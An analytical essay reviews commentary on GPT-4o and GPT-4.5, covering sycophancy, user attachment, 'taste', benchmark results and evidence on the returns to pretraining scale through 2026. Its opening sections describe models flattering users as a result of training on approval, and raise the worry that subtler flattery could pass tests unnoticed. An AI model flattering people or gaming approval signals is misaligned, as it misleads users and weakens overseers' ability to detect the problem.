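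This only partly supports the guess of May 2024. It shows that training on approval can produce flattery, and that users may like the result enough to mislead the company, but it doesn't show that the same thing caused the manner in the demo. Mowshowitz understood the update to be OpenAI's first use of thumbs-up data as a reward. If he was right, that data can't explain a model from the year before. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, was less clear. It described such feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, and said that this time the company had given too much weight to short-term reactions. In any case, GPT-4o's original training already used people's preferences between answers, so approval had some influence from the start.

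Mowshowitz saw the sycophancy as an early and fairly harmless example of a problem he expects to get worse as models become more capable. He passed on one user's story that a GPT model had stopped speaking Croatian because Croatians gave more thumbs-down votes than other users. Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates his concern that when a company rewards one thing, it also rewards whatever comes with it. The sycophancy was easy to spot because it was crude. A model that flattered people more skilfully might have passed the same tests and drawn fewer complaints.

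### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users became very attached to GPT-4o, the model that had made Mowshowitz cringe. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had wanted more time to move over work such as creative brainstorming, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced a second and final removal, which took place on 13 February. Developers could still use the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

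Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026). This figure understates its appeal, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Some cared enough to build their own imitations before the deadline, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

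Mowshowitz had assumed, with regret, that many people would like the manner, and their loyalty suggests he was right, though we can't tell from it how much of the attraction was flattery. Someone who has spent a year writing stories with one model has good reasons to dislike a sudden change, even to a better model.

### Taste

A user had described GPT-4.5 as undercooked, meaning that OpenAI had spent too little time refining it after pretraining. Mowshowitz instead called GPT-4o "overbaked", two months before its sycophantic update. He thought OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o so heavily for practical purposes that it had lost something important, and he liked GPT-4.5 the way it was. He and other admirers of GPT-4.5 used the word "taste" for part of what they liked.

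Mowshowitz used "taste" to mean judgment in writing and aesthetics, including a feel for nuance, but he also asked what taste was. He worried that the word is circular. If taste is whatever people with taste prefer, nobody can show that a model has it except by asking those people, and anyone who disagrees lacks taste by definition. Some fans argued this way, and he remarked that many of those praising the model's taste did so in poor taste. He still believed the word referred to something real. He could roughly imagine a test for it, but not one that would stay useful once companies knew about it or trained on it.

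The economist Tyler Cowen was the most enthusiastic reviewer Mowshowitz found. Cowen saw GPT-4.5 as an attempt to improve aesthetics alone, and said he had laughed more at it that week than at any human. Mowshowitz was sure that OpenAI had hoped to improve everything at once and ended up with good taste. Another early tester called GPT-4.5 the first model that could actually write, and posted samples as evidence. Mowshowitz thought they were clearly better than the older model's, but not good.

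Andrej Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts without saying which was which, and let people vote. They preferred GPT-4's answer on four of the five. Mowshowitz agreed with the voters on all but one, choosing GPT-4 three times and GPT-4.5 twice. On the three where he chose GPT-4, he thought both answers were bad and picked the less awful one. He then asked Claude to guess which model wrote each answer and pick the better ones, and its choices looked random. He called the result super disappointing.

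Five prompts are too few to show that GPT-4.5 writes worse. If voters preferred it on 60 percent of all such prompts, it would still win at most one of a random five about 9 percent of the time. The result is much stronger evidence against the claim that GPT-4.5 is obviously the better writer. If voters preferred it on 90 percent of prompts, it would do this badly only about once in 2,000 tries. These figures are only a rough guide because Karpathy picked the prompts himself.

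Admirers could reply that the voters had no taste. Nabeel Qureshi, a writer on technology, found the difference between the two poems stark and obvious, and Mowshowitz recalled studies in which people preferred GPT-4's poetry to that of great human poets. Mowshowitz mostly voted with the crowd, so this reply is weaker coming from him, but he still credited GPT-4.5 with excellent taste.

A better defence is that taste shows over a long conversation, and five single answers can't capture it. One enthusiast had kept a chat going for two days and told doubters to talk to the model for longer. But people in such conversations know which model they are using and have time to grow fond of it. Karpathy feared that informal impressions were misleading, because samples were small and people tended to find what they expected. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, thought OpenAI could have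 done more to settle the matter, since critical thinking and idea generation can be measured and GPT-4.5 was good at both.

GPT-4.5 flattered people too. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes complained that it spent much of each answer acting aggressively ordinary and praising the user lavishly, with real insight and wordplay in between. The user said it followed instructions well apart from those habits. In an early chat, Mowshowitz asked GPT-4.5 how to get less bland writing from it. It drafted a custom instruction against boilerplate, hedging and generic politeness, and gave a success rate of 70 to 85 percent with no evident basis. He shortened the instruction to fit ChatGPT's 1,500-character limit and adopted it, so from then on he was using a slightly different GPT-4.5 from the one most subscribers got.

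## What GPT-4.5 implied about returns to pretraining scale

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as building on GPT-4o with a larger pretraining run. Outsiders commonly assumed that the run used about ten times as much computing power (compute) as GPT-4's, though OpenAI gave no figure. The argument over the model was therefore partly about how much better a model gets, and at what, when pretraining compute rises tenfold.

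Pretraining directly improves only the prediction of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to measure this. You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better: a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, while one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Loss tends to fall fairly predictably as compute rises, but each further drop of the same size takes several times more compute than the last.

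A model with lower loss may not score higher on every benchmark, and users may not notice a higher score if the old model already answered their questions well. Much of the disagreement about GPT-4.5 arose because some people looked at loss, others at benchmark scores, and others at whether they noticed an improvement.

### The timetable of May 2024

Nine months before GPT-4.5, Mowshowitz had explained how he would judge whether progress was stalling. Marcus had argued that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had it, and that every day without a model of that level was evidence of diminishing returns. Mowshowitz agreed that each day counted as evidence, but thought it was still very weak because GPT-4 was only 14 months old. He would update very little before about September 2024, and not by a large amount until about March 2025. If there was still no GPT-5-level model three years after GPT-4,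 he would presume there was a serious problem of some kind.

In Bayesian terms, the absence of a 5-level model is evidence of a stall only to the extent that one would have expected the model by now. To use invented numbers, someone might give a 25 percent chance that progress has stalled, and think that otherwise a 5-level model has a 20 percent chance of appearing within 18 months, 50 percent within two years and 90 percent within three. If none appears, the chance of a stall rises to 29 percent after 18 months, 40 percent after two years and 77 percent after three.

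Mowshowitz added that OpenAI might have a GPT-5 and not release it. Such a model would need months of further training and safety testing. It would also be slow and expensive to run, and would compete with GPT-4o for chips.

GPT-4.5 came out about two weeks before GPT-4's second anniversary. It was not a 5-level model, and Mowshowitz told readers it was not the quantum leap they might have hoped for. By his own timetable, he was due to become much more pessimistic. He said the results should change expectations, but he didn't say by how much or return to the timetable.

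The test soon became hard to apply. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, on 16 April 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The research group Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks into one score, puts o3 at 147 and GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, at 150. The two scores for o3 differ slightly, but either one places it most of the way from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

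If a 5-level model means a much more capable one, there is a good case that o3 met the test, about a month after Mowshowitz had planned to start worrying. GPT-5 met it in name, 29 months after GPT-4. This can't be settled precisely because nobody had defined how large a gain makes a level.

The larger problem is that OpenAI could pass the test by making a smarter model in any way. In May 2024 the obvious way was a bigger pretraining run, so the absence of GPT-5 looked like evidence about pretraining. Once OpenAI had reasoning models, it could pass the test without any progress in pretraining.

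### What the larger model was better at

GPT-4.5's clearest gain was in factual knowledge. It scored 62.5 percent on SimpleQA, well above GPT-4o and also above the reasoning model o1, which scored 47 percent. Another 37.1 percent of GPT-4.5's answers were wrong, so it almost never declined to answer and still guessed when it lacked the knowledge.

GPT-4.5 was weaker at coding. It did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and Mowshowitz called it vastly worse there than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model. But Scott Wu, who runs the coding company Cognition, reported that the two models scored about the same overall on his company's own benchmark, with GPT-4.5 stronger on software architecture and Claude stronger on writing and editing code. METR, an independent evaluator, tested how long a task each model could handle, and GPT-4.5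 scored below both o1 and an earlier Claude.

GPT-4.5 did, however, take first place on one coding benchmark. This was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, which it solved with notably short programs. Epoch AI later found that AI progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML's second version, which allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on this kind of work. Perhaps a larger base model helps most on tasks that this training hasn't yet covered, though one benchmark is weak evidence for this.

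On professional queries, OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 63 percent of the time, an Elo lead of about 92 points. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who covers AI, warned against underestimating this, because the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 percent of the time. That is a lead of about 147 points, so GPT-4.5's improvement was a little over three fifths the size of GPT-4's, which nearly everybody had found impressive.

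Mowshowitz thought the win rates weren't that high and the effects were subtle, but he wanted to see the test repeated with an "about the same" button, or without the questions GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. If half the questions were like that and testers split evenly on them, GPT-4.5 must have won 76 percent of the others, a lead of 200 Elo points. GPT-4's win rate over GPT-3.5 would need a similar correction, though probably a smaller one, because GPT-3.5 left more room for improvement.

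### Had scaling failed?

Marcus thought the release supported what he had said for years. He called GPT-4.5 mostly a "nothing burger" and said that scaling data and compute was not a physical law. David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued more narrowly that the release further undermined the idea that straight lines on publicised metrics are a useful way to measure progress. He also thought the model was strong evidence that OpenAI had lost its key talent to competitors. These two points are in tension, because a large run by a weakened team is weaker evidence of what large runs can do.

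Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, was puzzled by the disappointment with GPT-4.5. Until then, a tenfold increase in training compute had come with gains of about 10 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 20 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and AIME. By that standard, the improvement from pretraining was at least as large as people should have expected. The trend is only a rough guide, because models trained with more compute usually also have better data and post-training.

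Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. Reasoning could still be improved with little compute because companies had only begun to work on it. But he expected reasoning to eventually reach what he called log-linear returns too, where each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. A bigger pretraining run could then be worthwhile again.

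Two forecasters of AI progress pushed back their estimates of when very advanced AI would arrive. Eli Lifland cited GPT-4.5's modest improvement over GPT-4o, its weak coding and its price. Daniel Kokotajlo said his median estimate had slipped to 2028, mostly because of a different argument, but no doubt partly because of the apparent slowdown in pretraining.

Whether this was the right response depends on McGrew's point. A slowdown in pretraining needn't slow AI as a whole if companies can move their compute to something that works better. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes came before GPT-4.5, so overall progress was already accelerating when Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed their forecasts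 back. Manheim was right that straight lines would mislead, but on these measures they would have underestimated progress.

Mowshowitz called GPT-4.5's benchmarks and its general performance on non-aesthetic tasks clearly disappointing, in ways that should inform expectations. He answered McGrew with a "perhaps". He thought scale and reasoning bring largely different benefits, at least as companies currently use them, so one can't simply replace the other. He also thought a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might have new capabilities, but might cost too much to run.

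Cowen made a stronger claim, calling GPT-4.5 "one input in a nearly fixed proportions production function". A car factory with plenty of wheels and few chassis gains nothing from more wheels. Similarly, a better base model might look barely improved until someone adds reasoning, and then improve a lot. If Mowshowitz is right that the benefits are separate, combining a better base model with reasoning should give roughly the sum of both, whereas if Cowen is right, it should give more. GPT-4.5 had the better base model but not the reasoning, so its results could not show which of them was right.

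Later evidence supports the idea that both ingredients matter. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much OpenAI could gain without a better base model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equally good base models, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores in the whole group (plausibly 35 to 75 percent as fast), so roughly the other half of the progress came with better pretraining. Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for companies like OpenAI that keep their models private.

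### Why GPT-4.5 was a poor experiment

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o differed in training as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale. OpenAI had spent much longer tuning GPT-4o for practical use, which helped the smaller model. In GPT-4.5's favour, OpenAI said it had used new supervision techniques, including training on data derived from smaller models. One sceptic quoted in the review suspected that whatever magic people detected came from reinforcement learning rather than scale.

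The difference in compute may also have been much smaller than tenfold. A reader of the review on LessWrong estimated that models like GPT-4o might already have used four or five times the compute of the original GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 only three or four times as much as those models. Sevilla's rule would then predict a gain of just five or six points on GPQA, far below GPT-4.5's actual gain of 20. That seems too large for pretraining alone, so probably either post-training contributed or the compute estimate is wrong.

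GPT-4.5 may also have been old by the time it was released. Mowshowitz found it plausible that OpenAI had finished training it in the summer of 2024, decided it wasn't worth offering at such a high price, and released it once it had more chips and faced pressure from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That would explain a poor showing against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which benefited from newer methods, but it is a weaker explanation for a poor showing against GPT-4o, which had come out in the spring of 2024.

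Mowshowitz also considered that OpenAI might not have done a great job. Elon Musk's company xAI had put a giant amount of compute into its model Grok 3 and, he thought, got less from it than one would hope. Two disappointing large runs could mean that such runs are hard to do well, or that greater size no longer brings worthwhile gains. He thought OpenAI had at least got more out of its run than xAI had, in new ways.

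Another LessWrong reader raised an objection that none of these excuses quite answers. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, people quickly shared many examples where the new model was plainly different. With GPT-4, they had to look in trick questions or obscure subjects, but they found examples easily. GPT-4.5's admirers instead posted pairs of similar answers and appealed to taste, which the reader took as an accidental admission of defeat. GPT-4.5 also still made easy mistakes about obscure facts, such as describing Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, as an Israeli blogger and activist.

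The same reader said that clear wins are always hard to find when one model has only about twice the compute of another, and suggested that a tenfold increase may now feel the way a twofold one used to. The reader who had estimated GPT-4o's compute replied that no single step looks large now because people see many models of intermediate strength, and that the difference would be obvious in a comparison with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. A third reader was unpersuaded, and said that a large jump from that model would still stand out. The sceptics had the stronger case on noticeable usefulness, which was the subject of the exchange, but they could not tell whether GPT-4.5 predicted text better, because OpenAI had not published its loss.

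### OpenAI publishes its loss

That changed on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It argued that AI companies should use prediction loss as a shared measure of progress, and it gave the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which had come out almost three years earlier. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that GPT-4.5 was an exception because of its size. GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so the large pretraining run had produced a much better predictor about a year before OpenAI's regular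 models caught up. In early 2025, outsiders could see only that the run had added a lot of factual knowledge and not much else.

Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Since loss is a logarithm, the probability a model typically assigns to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and at an annual rate of 17 percent after it. At these rates, loss fell further in nine months than in the previous three years.

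This is hard to reconcile with the view that returns to pretraining had run out. It also means Mowshowitz's timetable was right in an odd way. OpenAI's pretraining had been in trouble and recovered just before the three years were up, but reasoning models had hidden the trouble from anyone who looked only at capability.

The new figures don't show that scale caused the recovery. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training compute. Without it, readers can't separate the effect of a larger run from the effect of better methods. Better methods alone can make a large difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and published designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models' abilities as much as using 12 times more compute would have, and the gain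 from better designs was equivalent to using 3.7 times more. These runs were much smaller than commercial ones, so the exact ratios may not apply to OpenAI's.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) complained that METR had left out the most ordinary explanation for the jump. gw wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have fixed its problems and done several larger runs, using the research and chips it had accumulated in the meantime. In that case, the steep line would partly reflect catching up, and the chart couldn't separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. This explanation also makes poor execution a more believable reason for GPT-4.5's disappointing reception, since the model came out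 in the middle of those two years.

The measurement may also be unreliable. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but acknowledged that OpenAI had used only a small amount of held-out text. Because that text is code, a company could lower the loss by training on more code, without making the model better at everything else.

Mowshowitz passed on a concern that the figures for the flat stretch before 2026 might not correct for GPT-4o's new way of splitting text into tokens. If a new method divides the same passage into 40 tokens instead of 50, each token carries more of the text and is harder to guess, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good. An uncorrected change could therefore hide some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

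Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would leave out what a model learns afterwards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed this when he published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Mowshowitz thought loss missed at least half the picture, but still considered it a good candidate for tracking progress. He took OpenAI's figures as further reason to think progress was accelerating.

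GPT-4.5 is probably better evidence than the steep line of 2026 on the narrower question of what scale does. It differed from OpenAI's other models of the time mainly in size, and it was much better at prediction. How much compute that lead required is still unknown.
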